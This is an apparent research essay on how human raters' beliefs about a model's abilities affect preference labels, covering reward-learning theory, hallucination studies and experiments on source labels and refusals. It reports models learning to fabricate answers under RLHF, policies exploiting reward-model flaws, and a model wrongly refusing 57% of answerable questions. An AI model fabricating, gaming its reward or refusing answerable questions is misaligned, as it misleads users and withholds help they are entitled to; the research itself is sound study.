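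The condition on the long run also excludes some natural beliefs. For example, a rater violates it by believing that a car may either reach its destination or go over a cliff, and will then stay where it ends up. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states and actions to the problem fixes some violations.

An experiment tested the method with two simulated raters on a grid of 25 cells. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward function for both from comparisons of three-step trajectories. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the simulated rater's expectations about the future were larger, and faster when both trajectories in a pair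 ended in the same state. The simulated raters followed the method's model of how raters choose exactly, so the experiment measures how much data the method needs but not whether people choose that way.

The bootstrapped model is a fairly safe assumption even if raters choose in some other way. If they choose by partial return, the learner can set V to zero everywhere and still find the right reward. But a learner that assumes partial return can get the reward wrong when raters choose by bootstrapped return. Suppose one action earns 0 and leads to a state worth 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1. The rater adds these up and scores the actions 1 and −0.5. A learner given this pair often enough will conclude that the first action has the higher reward, even though all the rater's beliefs may be true. If raters judge each step by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs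 about the environment, the bootstrapped model also gets the reward wrong, as do the other two models that Marklund and Van Roy compare.

The theorem is harder to apply to chatbots. For a language model, the state is usually everything written so far, so two different replies never end in the same state and their values never cancel. Comparing two finished replies gives only r + V for each, which again leaves one number for several unknowns. The theorem is easier to apply to agents that work in a shared environment. Two coding agents can leave a repository in the same state by different routes, and a rater comparing those routes has no reason to expect different futures from them.

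### Judging by what the trained model will manage

Dandekar and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about the same kind of rater. They want her expectations of the model to be accurate and to shape the labels.

The main example is a car with two routes to its destination, a short road along the edge of a cliff and a long one well away from it. A rater watches a clip of the car taking the short road safely and prefers it because it is faster. Training on that preference teaches the car to drive near the edge. If the trained car copies the route imperfectly, or drives badly after the point where the clip ended, it goes over the cliff. So if the rater expects the trained car to be clumsy, she should prefer the long road, even though the drive she watched on the short one was flawless.

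A small decision problem, adapted from Knox and colleagues, isolates the part of the risk that comes after the first action. In the first state, the system chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action leads to an outcome worth 0. The risky action leads to a second state, where one move wins and the other loses. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the system loses with probability p, the risky action is worth 1 − 2p. A rater who thinks p is 0.1 will value the risky action at 0.8 and prefer it. If the trained system loses 70% of the time, following her preference yields −0.4 on average, compared with 0 for the safe action. A rater who is too pessimistic trains a capable system to choose the safe action when the risky one is worth more.

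Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief for a rater relative to a fixed, finite set of pairs to label. Some ways of labelling these pairs produce a trained policy with the highest expected return, written π*_post, and the ideal belief is one that leads a rater to give those labels. This policy is the best that training on these pairs can achieve, but it may still be imperfect. If raters could give unlimited labels without noise, and the system could represent any policy, the ideal would be to assume perfect play. The advice to take ability into account therefore applies when the system has limits that labelling cannot remove, or when the set of labels is small.

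In practice, they recommend telling raters about the model's known limitations, or showing them representative samples of the current policy's behaviour between rounds of training. Their experiment with videos of a simulated car suggests that such samples shift people's ratings. But the ideal belief is about the policy after training, and a rater who has just watched the current policy may well underestimate the trained one.

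### The bound on lost return

Dandekar and colleagues also try to limit how much a wrong belief can cost. Let δ be the gap between the rater's value for one action in one state and the ideal belief's value for it. Their theorem says

J(π_δ) ≥ J(π*_post) − δ / (1 − γ)

where J is a policy's expected return and π_δ is the policy trained on this rater's labels. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10δ. With γ = 0.99, it is at most 100δ.

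The theorem assumes that raters compare single steps and choose without noise, that the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, and that training produces a deterministic policy consistent with every label. An appendix extends the result to noisy choices and to several errors at once, weighting each error by how often the trained policy visits the state it concerns. A false belief about a rarely visited state therefore does little harm. The argument does not cover neural networks, where a label about one state can change behaviour in others.

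The proof goes as follows. Under these assumptions, the trained policy takes whichever action the rater values most in each state. An error about action a′ in state s′ can therefore change the policy only in s′. A standard result by Kakade and Langford then gives the loss exactly:

loss = [ d(s′) / (1 − γ) ] · [ Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s′, a′) ]

Here a\* is the action that π*_post takes in s′, d(s′) is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in s′, and Q is the actual value of taking each action and then following π*_post. Since d(s′) is at most 1, the bound follows if the second bracket is at most δ.

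That last step has a gap. δ measures the distance between two beliefs, but the bracket contains the policy's actual values. Dandekar and colleagues define an ideal belief by the labels it produces, and they say they do not derive it from π*_post. A belief can produce the right labels and still be far from the actual values.

The safe-or-risky problem is a counterexample to the bound. Let γ be 0.9, and let raters also label the final move, so that the trained system always wins once it takes the risk. A rater who believes the system would win 51% of the time values the risky action at 0.018 and prefers it. Her belief produces the best policy, so it counts as ideal. A rater who believes it would win 49% of the time values the risky action at −0.018 and prefers the safe one. The two values differ by 0.036, so the loss should be at most 0.36 under the bound, but it is actually 0.9, the discounted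 value of a certain win.

The theorem holds if we also assume that the ideal belief's values match the actual values of π*_post, at least in the state where the rater goes wrong. The ideal rater in the example would then have to regard a win as certain, and δ would be 0.918, which gives a bound of 9.18. Dandekar and colleagues probably intend this assumption, since they also describe the ideal belief as accurate. But it makes the result less reassuring, because a rater who is almost right about which action is better can still be badly wrong about how much is at stake.

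### What happened in the gridworld

Dandekar and colleagues then tested the idea on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. Even after training, the system took a random action with probability ε, which represented limits that training can't remove. Simulated raters labelled 100 random trajectories on the assumption that this probability was ε′. The table gives the return after training, averaged over 20 runs.

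| The rater assumes | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε′ = 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| ε′ = 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| ε′ = 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| ε′ = 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Raters with the correct belief about ε produced the highest return in three of the four columns. The exception is ε = 0.1, where they produced a return of 1.47, compared with 3.11 for raters who assumed perfect execution. That difference of 1.64 is larger than the advantage of the correct belief in the two noisier columns, where it beat assuming perfect execution by 0.37 for ε = 0.3 (with slightly overlapping error intervals) and 1.09 for ε = 0.5. Returns also don't fall steadily as the belief moves away from the truth, since at ε = 0.5 the lowest return came from raters who assumed 0.1 rather than 0.

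So the results support a weaker claim than the theory does. When a system is clumsy enough, raters who assume it is perfect lead it too close to the cliffs. When it is only slightly clumsy, assuming it is perfect may work better than knowing how clumsy it is. The experiment also leaves out the most obvious comparison, a learner that receives the rewards themselves and is free to work out from its own stumbles how far from the cliffs it should stay.

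### Teaching a language model to guess

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent of the cliff road is a question whose answer the model doesn't know. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed this in a 2023 talk, *RL and Truthfulness*. According to The Decoder, he began with fine-tuning on example answers, such as "Solo" for the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" This example teaches a model that already has the fact to state what it knows, but it teaches a model without the fact to produce a plausible title anyway. The example answer is correct in both cases, and the person who wrote it usually can't tell whether the model knows the fact.

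An earlier Alignment Forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, argues that an expert who knows more than the model rarely needs to ask questions or look things up. A model that imitates her won't do so either, and will guess the missing facts. The post also argues that if the expert knows less than the model, the model learns to be too hesitant.

This argument is about demonstrations, but it also applies to some preference labels. Suppose a rater compares two biographies of a minor politician, a detailed and accurate one from a stronger model and a short, cautious one. She prefers the detailed one, and developers use her label to train a weaker model by DPO. The weaker model lacks the knowledge behind the details, but it can still learn that biographies should contain dates of birth and names of schools. The rater's preference was reasonable and her factual beliefs were correct, but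 she rewarded a kind of answer that the weaker model can't reliably produce.

The situation is different when the model writes the replies itself and the rater can check them. Schulman's remedy was to show the model some examples of expressing doubt, then use reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Goldberg (2023) explains why in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A model that makes things up will sometimes be right by luck, but most of its inventions will score badly, so it learns to rely on what it knows or to abstain. He suggests a high score for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining, and a strongly negative one for errors, and warns that the balance is hard to get right. He limits the argument to questions the model has to answer from its own knowledge, not summaries of a supplied text or creative writing.

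Schulman himself listed reasons why ordinary RLHF falls short of this. Raters often lack the information to check a claim, so they reward "what's convincing, what sounds right". A ranking of two answers also doesn't measure how much better one is than the other, and whether a model should risk a guess depends on that difference.

### Tests of the argument

Readers of Goldberg's post objected that, in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than those that also went through RLHF. Another reader replied that the difference was small and held only for the largest model. Neither comparison separated questions the model could answer from those it could not, but later experiments did.

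*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them.

A mechanism other than the one Schulman describes can produce the same result. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points when half the training examples were new to the model, and stayed level when none were. They then taught models invented facts about things with either realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, or random strings of characters for names. Facts about realistic names damaged the model's existing knowledge, and more of them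 did more damage, while even a million facts about random strings did almost none. The names should not have mattered if fine-tuning simply taught a habit of answering regardless of knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a main cause is interference between new facts and similar old ones.

However, they count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer that question correctly, so they are measuring forgetting. Schulman was mostly concerned with questions that the model could never answer, and his explanation may still be correct for those.

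Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested that case more directly. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, with the same number of "I don't know" labels in each. In one version the labels were on questions that the original model tended to get wrong, and in the other they were spread at random. The first version said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar, while the second said it about equally often regardless of familiarity. So when a model learns by imitation, it helps a great deal if whoever supplies the answers takes into account what the model knows.

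Limiting the training answers to what the model knows can make it more accurate but less informative. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed from the training answers every claim that the base model could not consistently recall. They asked the model five questions about each claim, sampled two answers to each question, and kept the claim if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. This kept about 79% of the claims that required knowledge. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims supported by evidence rose from 36% with ordinary fine-tuning to 56%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up, though on a second benchmark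 the new model also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

Pretraining can also cause a model to guess, before any fine-tuning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, proves that pretraining on error-free text would still produce a model that makes errors. Even a rater who perfectly matched her labels to the model's knowledge would therefore start with a model that already guesses. In a talk on the same work, Vempala argues that later training makes the problem worse when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

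### Leaving ability to the optimiser

Vempala's point concerns values, and it suggests a different answer to Dandekar and colleagues. Raters, or developers on their behalf, could state what a correct answer, an error and an admission of not knowing are each worth. Training would then reflect the model's ability through its own successes and failures, so nobody would have to estimate it.

Kang and colleagues have the best evidence that this can work. They trained the model by reinforcement learning with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but increasingly abstained on them when abstaining earned 0. With abstaining at 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 60%. The reward contained no information about which questions the model could answer,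 but the model used the results of its own attempts to learn roughly when to abstain.

Labels that express only values also remain valid when the model changes. Ben preferred the chatbot's admission that it didn't know because he doubted it would answer correctly. If developers later give it a search tool that makes it right 90% of the time, training on his old labels will still make it abstain, even though by his own values it should now answer. If the developers had recorded those values instead and could check the answers, they would only need to retrain the model.

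A rater who considers the model's ability may also count the same weakness twice. Suppose she knows an answer is correct but marks it down because the model usually gets such questions wrong. The optimiser already adjusts for the wrong answers, because they get low scores. If she marks down the correct ones as well, the model gets less reward for the attempts she wants it to repeat, and it may lose a skill it was beginning to acquire.

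But the optimiser can do this only if it learns from the model's own attempts, which rules out fine-tuning on someone else's answers and DPO on a fixed set of replies from other models. The consequences also have to appear during training. A simulated car can go over a cliff thousands of times and learn to keep its distance, but if an agent deletes a company's old database before building the new one, a rater may judge its work before anyone finds out whether it could finish. The rater then has to predict the rest, and Dandekar and colleagues are right that she should predict it accurately.

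The reward must also be reliable where the model is weak. Kang and colleagues found that reward models also make errors on unfamiliar inputs, and that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. The Alignment Forum post adds that reinforcement learning rewards good calibration but also encourages the policy to exploit flaws in the reward. The usual KL penalty limits this, but it penalizes improvements in calibration as much as any other change.

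The hardest condition to meet is that someone can tell whether each answer is correct. When raters can check an answer, they don't need to consider the model's ability, and it seems better not to. If they can't check, a score for "It opened in 1911" has to include some estimate of how often the model gets such things right, and Ana and Ben disagree about that estimate.

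## Do beliefs about an AI's abilities change the ratings people give?

Ana and Ben are invented, so their labels can't show whether real raters let their estimate of a system's abilities affect their choices. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with clips of a simulated self-driving car, because most people understand the trade-offs of driving without training.

### A crash video and fifteen pairs of clips

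The researchers randomly assigned an initial 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another watched the car set off from the same spot, drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw no video. In the instructions, the researchers told everyone that their answers would help improve the car. They hoped this would make people think about how a learning car might behave, and not only about the clips.

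Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. In one pair, the car stayed behind a slow driver in the first clip and overtook in the other, getting further down the road. Participants said which clip they preferred and why, how strongly they preferred it, and how confident they were.

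People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen the good drive did. The researchers averaged each person's answers and compared the three groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses the rank order of scores. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.033). Follow-up tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, found a difference between the two video groups (p = 0.015). The control group did not differ significantly from the crash group (p = 0.229) or the good-drive group (p = 0.847). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would have a more cautious score than one from the good-drive group about 65% of the time.

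These figures come from 138 people, 46 in each group. Most of the other participants failed attention checks, which required them to strongly prefer, with extreme confidence, a car that drove normally over one that hit a guardrail or ran a red light. This left 146 people, and the researchers removed eight at random to make the groups equal in size.

Dandekar and colleagues also discarded every answer given with less than extreme confidence, reasoning that low confidence on online platforms often reflects boredom or haste. But the choice between a brisk legal overtake and a patient wait was designed to be close, so an attentive person might well be unsure. Participants also reported their confidence after watching the videos, so the videos may have affected which answers were kept as well as which clips people liked. Dandekar and colleagues expect that a less conservative analysis would strengthen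 the result, but they tested only the confident answers.

To check that the videos had changed beliefs, the researchers asked people in the video groups which skills the car should learn, and had GPT-4 score the replies for safety from 1 to 10. Replies from the crash group scored lower. This is weak evidence about what people believed the car could do, because someone who has just watched a car hit an obstacle will naturally write that it should learn to avoid obstacles, whatever they expect of it after training. Watching a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general. Another group that watched a human driver crash would have helped to separate this general caution from beliefs about the car.

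The experiment is still evidence that raters judge more than what a clip shows, since all the groups drew on the same clips. It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots, because a driver's mistake can kill someone in a way that is easy to picture, and raters of text rarely receive instructions that invite them to think about what the model will learn.

### Calibrating raters or manipulating them

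Dandekar and colleagues recommend two remedies. One is to tell raters about the model's limits, which may work only if they have the technical knowledge to use the information. The other is to show raters the model's current behaviour between rounds of training, which adds only one step to the usual process.

Anyone who can shift labels this way can also shift them in the developer's favor. The paper considers showing samples to raters calibration if the samples are representative, such as unfiltered runs of the current policy, and manipulation if the selection hides the policy's failures.

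Both videos in the experiment failed this standard because the researchers chose each one for what it showed. That is reasonable in an experiment, but it means the study tested whether a video can influence raters, not whether representative samples make their beliefs more accurate.

Verbal descriptions may also change people's beliefs less than videos do. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found that describing a system as adaptive raised people's expectations and their later ratings of it, but found no sign that the description affected their performance. In a follow-up, *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people kept high expectations of a sham AI system even when the description was negative. A developer who adds a line about the model's weaknesses to the rating instructions should therefore check that raters believe it.

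### What people expect of language models

Calibration is useful only if raters' beliefs are wrong to begin with. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes some people who underestimate the models by dismissing them as autocomplete and others who overestimate them by treating them as minds. Lin also cites research in which users confused generating an answer with searching for one. Ana makes the same mistake if the chatbot never looked the library up.

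Experiments on specific answers often find that people overestimate the model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers were right. On multiple-choice questions, people were too confident, and the model's usual explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The model's internal probabilities were a much better guide. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate AI systems relative to themselves and expect a system that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

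Someone who can do calculus can nearly always add, so it is reasonable to expect a person who solves hard problems to solve easier ones. This expectation fails for language models, whose strengths are more uneven. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people judged how hard tasks were for a language model by how hard they are for humans, although the two did not match.

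Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of how it will do on another. They define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′. Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer x correctly, then saw its answer to x′ and could revise their estimate.

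For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their mind, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and retrained it between rounds of the survey. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. BERT could then predict fairly well which pairs would change a belief. According to its predictions, a wrong answer changes people's minds more often (46% of the time) than a right one (32%). In the driving results, the crash group also differed more from the control group than the good-drive group did, but neither group's difference from the control group was significant.

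A better model can do worse when people decide what to use it for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. After a few questions, a user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so she asks it only arithmetic questions and it gets them all right. She sees the second solve a hard calculus problem and trusts it with all mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, even though it can answer every question that the first can.

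To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's predicted beliefs against the models' actual answers:

score = y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the harm from trusting a wrong answer divided by the benefit from trusting a right one. Someone with these stakes should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

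| Model | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models tested when mistakes carried a small penalty and worst when they carried a large one. But the differences in the last column are tiny, and they rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimate of what people would believe. That column counts almost only the questions a model gets wrong, and a score of about 0.38 means that people gave the model roughly a 60% chance of answering them correctly. This held for weak and strong models alike, so the firmer conclusion is that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than Alpaca, but they were about as hard to foresee.

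These models are from 2023, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalizations to change with experience. A rater may still generalize in a similar way within a single reply, by checking one claim, finding it correct, and trusting the rest.

### Telling people they have a better model than they do

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, came closer to the driving experiment. They gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Before using it, each person saw a page giving the name, release year and ability scores of a model from the same family. The page described the assigned model accurately for a third of participants, overstated its abilities for another third, and understated them for the rest. Everyone then used the model to recreate an image, write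 a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

Before the tasks, people given the flattering description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those given the modest one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. People given the flattering description used weaker models on average, because a description can't oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so the remaining gap probably understates the description's effect.

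The description also changed how people worked. In the acronym task, people who thought they had a strong model submitted text about twice as similar to the model's wording as people who thought they had a weak one. The description did not significantly affect the quality of the result, which depended on the model they actually used.

Performance on the tasks did not predict how people's impressions changed, but whether they felt the model had met their expectations did. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model. However, their measure of performance was noisy. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.3, no better than the raters' scores correlated with one another. This noise could have hidden a real relationship, so the result doesn't show that people ignored quality. The researchers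 also extend their conclusion to leaderboards built on users' votes, but nobody in the study chose between two replies.

### The same text under another name

Some researchers keep the text the same and change only the stated author, so any difference in ratings comes from the label. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) used the format closest to RLHF. They collected 16,200 choices between a human-written text and an AI-written one, with no source labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Without labels, people could barely tell the texts apart. The table gives the share who preferred the text that a human actually wrote.

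| Task | No source labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuading | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

We can use the Bradley–Terry model to compare the influence of the labels with that of the texts. If T is the reward gap due to the texts and L the gap due to the labels, the log-odds of choosing the human text are T + L with correct labels and T − L with swapped ones. For rephrasing, these log-odds are 0.61 and −0.77, so T is −0.08 and L is 0.69, which makes the labels' effect more than eight times the size of the texts'. L is 0.81 for summaries and 0.67 for persuasion.

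Zhu and colleagues worry that RLHF could train models to produce whatever raters think is human writing. In ordinary comparisons, though, raters usually know that a model wrote both replies, so a general dislike of AI lowers both scores and cancels out. That dislike can affect the comparison when one reply seems more human than the other, or when raters compare a model's reply with a person's.

Elsewhere, labels have smaller and less uniform effects. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, told 100 people that a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help had written a set of medical answers. The label had little effect on most ratings. Participants found accurate AI answers more trustworthy when they were labeled as a doctor's, but this was not true of inaccurate ones. Without any label, laypeople rated the inaccurate AI answers valid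 87% of the time, compared with 81% for real doctors' answers. These raters' main problem was therefore that they couldn't judge the medical content, which a label could not fix.

In a study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew the source of each answer rated AI answers much lower than doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know the source rated the two about the same. But the first group had only three physicians and the second had six different ones, so differences in how strict the individual physicians were could explain part of the gap between the groups.

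In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the overall quality of AI-written advice higher when it was labelled "Expert" than when it had no label (d = 0.47, about half a standard deviation), while relabelling experts' advice made little difference. Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to prevent these effects. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels influenced even people who knew AI systems well, and frequent users in the study by Morabito and colleagues were as susceptible to the description as anyone else.

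Replacing human raters with a model may increase the bias that comes from beliefs about who wrote a text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) compared literary passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions. The bias towards passages labelled as human-written was 13.7 percentage points in people and 34.3 points in AI judges.

### When a label changes more than a belief

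A label can change ratings without creating a mistaken belief, because some people care who wrote a text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated advice lower on emotional empathy when they thought an AI had written it (d = 0.21). The label had no significant effect on ratings of cognitive empathy (how well the writer understood the person), on which the AI's advice scored well above human advice. A reader may want sympathy from someone who can feel it, and this preference counts as a value because more facts about the model wouldn't change it. With medical answers, by contrast, the word "doctor" mostly serves as evidence that the answer is right.

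Ratings can also influence beliefs. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), telling people that named poets, and not an AI program, had written a set of poems raised ratings by 0.81 points out of 7. People who were told nothing rated poems they took to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they took to be AI-written, holding the poem fixed. This second group rated each poem before guessing its source, and they guessed "human" for 73% of their favourites, compared with 52% for the rest. Their guesses were wrong slightly more often than right, because they preferred the AI's poems. Some of them probably decided that a poem was human because they liked it. If a developer asks raters what they believed only after they have chosen, their choices may influence their answers in the same way.

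### The missing experiment with text

No published study appears to have repeated the driving experiment with people who label language model outputs for training. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) comes close in one respect, because it used short statements in two experiments to raise or lower expectations, and higher expectations led to higher scores for suggestions of equal quality. But its participants scored suggestions rather than choosing between a model's replies. Morabito's participants rated a model as a whole, and Zhu's labels were about who wrote a text rather than what a model can do.

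A proper test would give two groups the same pairs of replies and different information about the model. One group could see representative answers from an early version and the other from a late one, with both told that training will continue. The researchers would need to measure each belief as a probability, before the choice:

- **Output belief:** how likely is it that the library opened in 1911?
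- **Capability belief:** out of ten questions like this, how many will the model get right once training is over?
- **Honesty belief:** when the model says it can't verify something, how often is that true?

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* draws on research into how people infer qualities they can't see from cues they can, in which the reasons people give only partly match their judgements. Stated reasons alone therefore can't establish whether information about the AI's abilities made a reply seem more accurate or made accuracy seem more important, so raters should also say how accurate each reply seems. Some raters should get no questions at all, since being asked could change which reply they choose.

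Some pairs of replies should come with a verified answer, such as a date. If raters know the right date and information about the model still changes which reply they choose, that information has probably changed their general attitude to the model. In other pairs, one reply should attempt the question and the other should admit a limit, because beliefs about the model's abilities ought to matter most in that comparison.

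The analysis should keep the unsure answers. An 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in how often raters pick the confident reply would require about 1,560 independent comparisons per group. If each rater judges 15 pairs, each group needs at least 104 raters, and more in practice because one person's answers resemble each other. The last step would be to train a model on each group's labels and compare the results, which Dandekar and colleagues also leave to future work.

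## How do people judge hedges, refusals and admitted limits?

People usually rate a reply that admits a limit lower than one that attempts the question. The low rating can come from what the rater believes about the chatbot or from what she values. She may take "I can't verify the opening year" to mean that the chatbot is incompetent, or that it could answer but is being evasive. Her rating then rests on a belief, which may be false. Or she may accept that the chatbot can't verify the year and still mark the reply down because she values getting an answer.

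### What each explanation predicts

As before, let q be the chance a rater gives an answer of being true, and t and f what a true and a false answer are worth to her. If an admission is worth a, she prefers the attempt when

q · t + (1 − q) · f > a

If she values a false answer less than an admission, her choice depends on q, as Ana's and Ben's did. If she values it more, she prefers the attempt whatever she believes about the date. Her beliefs about the model can also change a, because she may value an admission less if she thinks it is an evasion.

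| What changes | If beliefs cause the low rating | If wanting an answer causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The rater learns that the attempted answer is false | She now prefers the admission | She still prefers the answer |
| The model gives a credible reason for declining | She rates the refusal higher | Her rating barely moves |
| The model declines several times | She thinks the system less competent | She is less satisfied, but thinks it no less competent |

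### Correct answers, fabricated answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy separately in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions each, such as "What happens if you swallow gum?", with replies that appeared as if an AI system were typing them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct answer and a plausible false one to each question, both two sentences long. All refusals were about capability, worded "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly so.

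Participants saw zero, two or four refusals. Half of the remaining replies were correct and half were fabricated. Some participants were also given a reason for each refusal, either that the system had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Correct answers | Fabricated answers | Refusals |
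|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Nahar and colleagues found that people were most satisfied with correct answers, then with fabricated ones, and least with refusals. People could partly tell correct answers from fabricated ones, rating their accuracy at about 3.9 and 3.1 out of 5, respectively. The researchers conclude that satisfaction reflects more than perceived accuracy and may depend on how much people value a definite answer. They warn that RLHF could therefore teach a model to guess rather than abstain.

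### Did people want false answers?

Participants in this experiment rated fabricated answers as less accurate than correct ones, but they didn't necessarily think the fabricated answers were false, since a score of 3.1 is near the middle of the scale. Someone who thinks an answer is about as likely to be right as wrong, and loses little if it is wrong, can reasonably prefer it to no answer. Their rating would then depend on an output belief.

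We can roughly estimate how people would have rated an answer they were sure was false. People who saw no refusals rated fabricated answers 0.92 points lower than correct ones for accuracy and 0.81 points lower for satisfaction. If satisfaction kept falling with perceived accuracy at that rate, an answer that seemed "not at all accurate" would score about 1.2. The same calculation gives 1.0 to 1.2 in the other groups. These scores are no better than the score for an unexplained refusal, and worse than the score for a rare refusal with a reason. The estimate is weak evidence because it extends a line through two averages well beyond the range of the data. But the results don't imply that people prefer an answer they know to be false.

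Participants' stated attitudes also suggest that they don't. At the end of the session, they mostly agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information (4.12 out of 5), but were neutral on whether they would rather get some answer than none (3.03). (The appendix lists the first item as reverse-coded, but 4.12 looks like the raw average.)

When refusals were rare, explaining them closed almost 40% of the gap in satisfaction between refusals and fabricated answers, although people still got no answer. The penalty therefore seems to depend partly on why people think the system declined. The reason may also be useful in itself, for example by telling people that sources conflict. When refusals were frequent, explanations raised satisfaction by only 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant. People may have stopped believing a reason they had heard several times, or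 grown tired of not getting answers. Nahar and colleagues did not ask whether participants believed the reasons.

Participants disliked the refusals but showed little sign of thinking the system incompetent because of them. They rated it overall on 13 items, including competence, reliability and usefulness, and the group that saw no refusals rated it only 0.09 points higher than the others did, a difference that could easily be chance.

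The results are also evidence against the idea that people penalise refusals simply because they want an answer. Nahar and colleagues measured each person's need for cognitive closure, or how much they want definite answers and dislike ambiguity. If this need caused the penalty, people with more of it should have penalised refusals more, but the gap in ratings between answers and refusals was almost the same at every level of need. This could be partly because unexplained refusals already scored close to the minimum of 1. People with a strong need for closure did rate systems that refused lower overall than the system that never refused, by 0.41 points.

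The questions may have made the refusals look evasive. Most participants used AI tools at least a few times a week and probably knew that a chatbot can explain what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini could answer these questions, so participants who suspected the refusals were unnecessary were right. Such suspicion can also be justified outside the experiment. In a test by Bang and colleagues, which Nahar and colleagues cite, a version of Llama 3.1 wrongly declined 57% of answerable questions. The experiment would have given better evidence about what participants value if it had used questions that models can't answer and had told participants so.

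### No credit for the answers that remain

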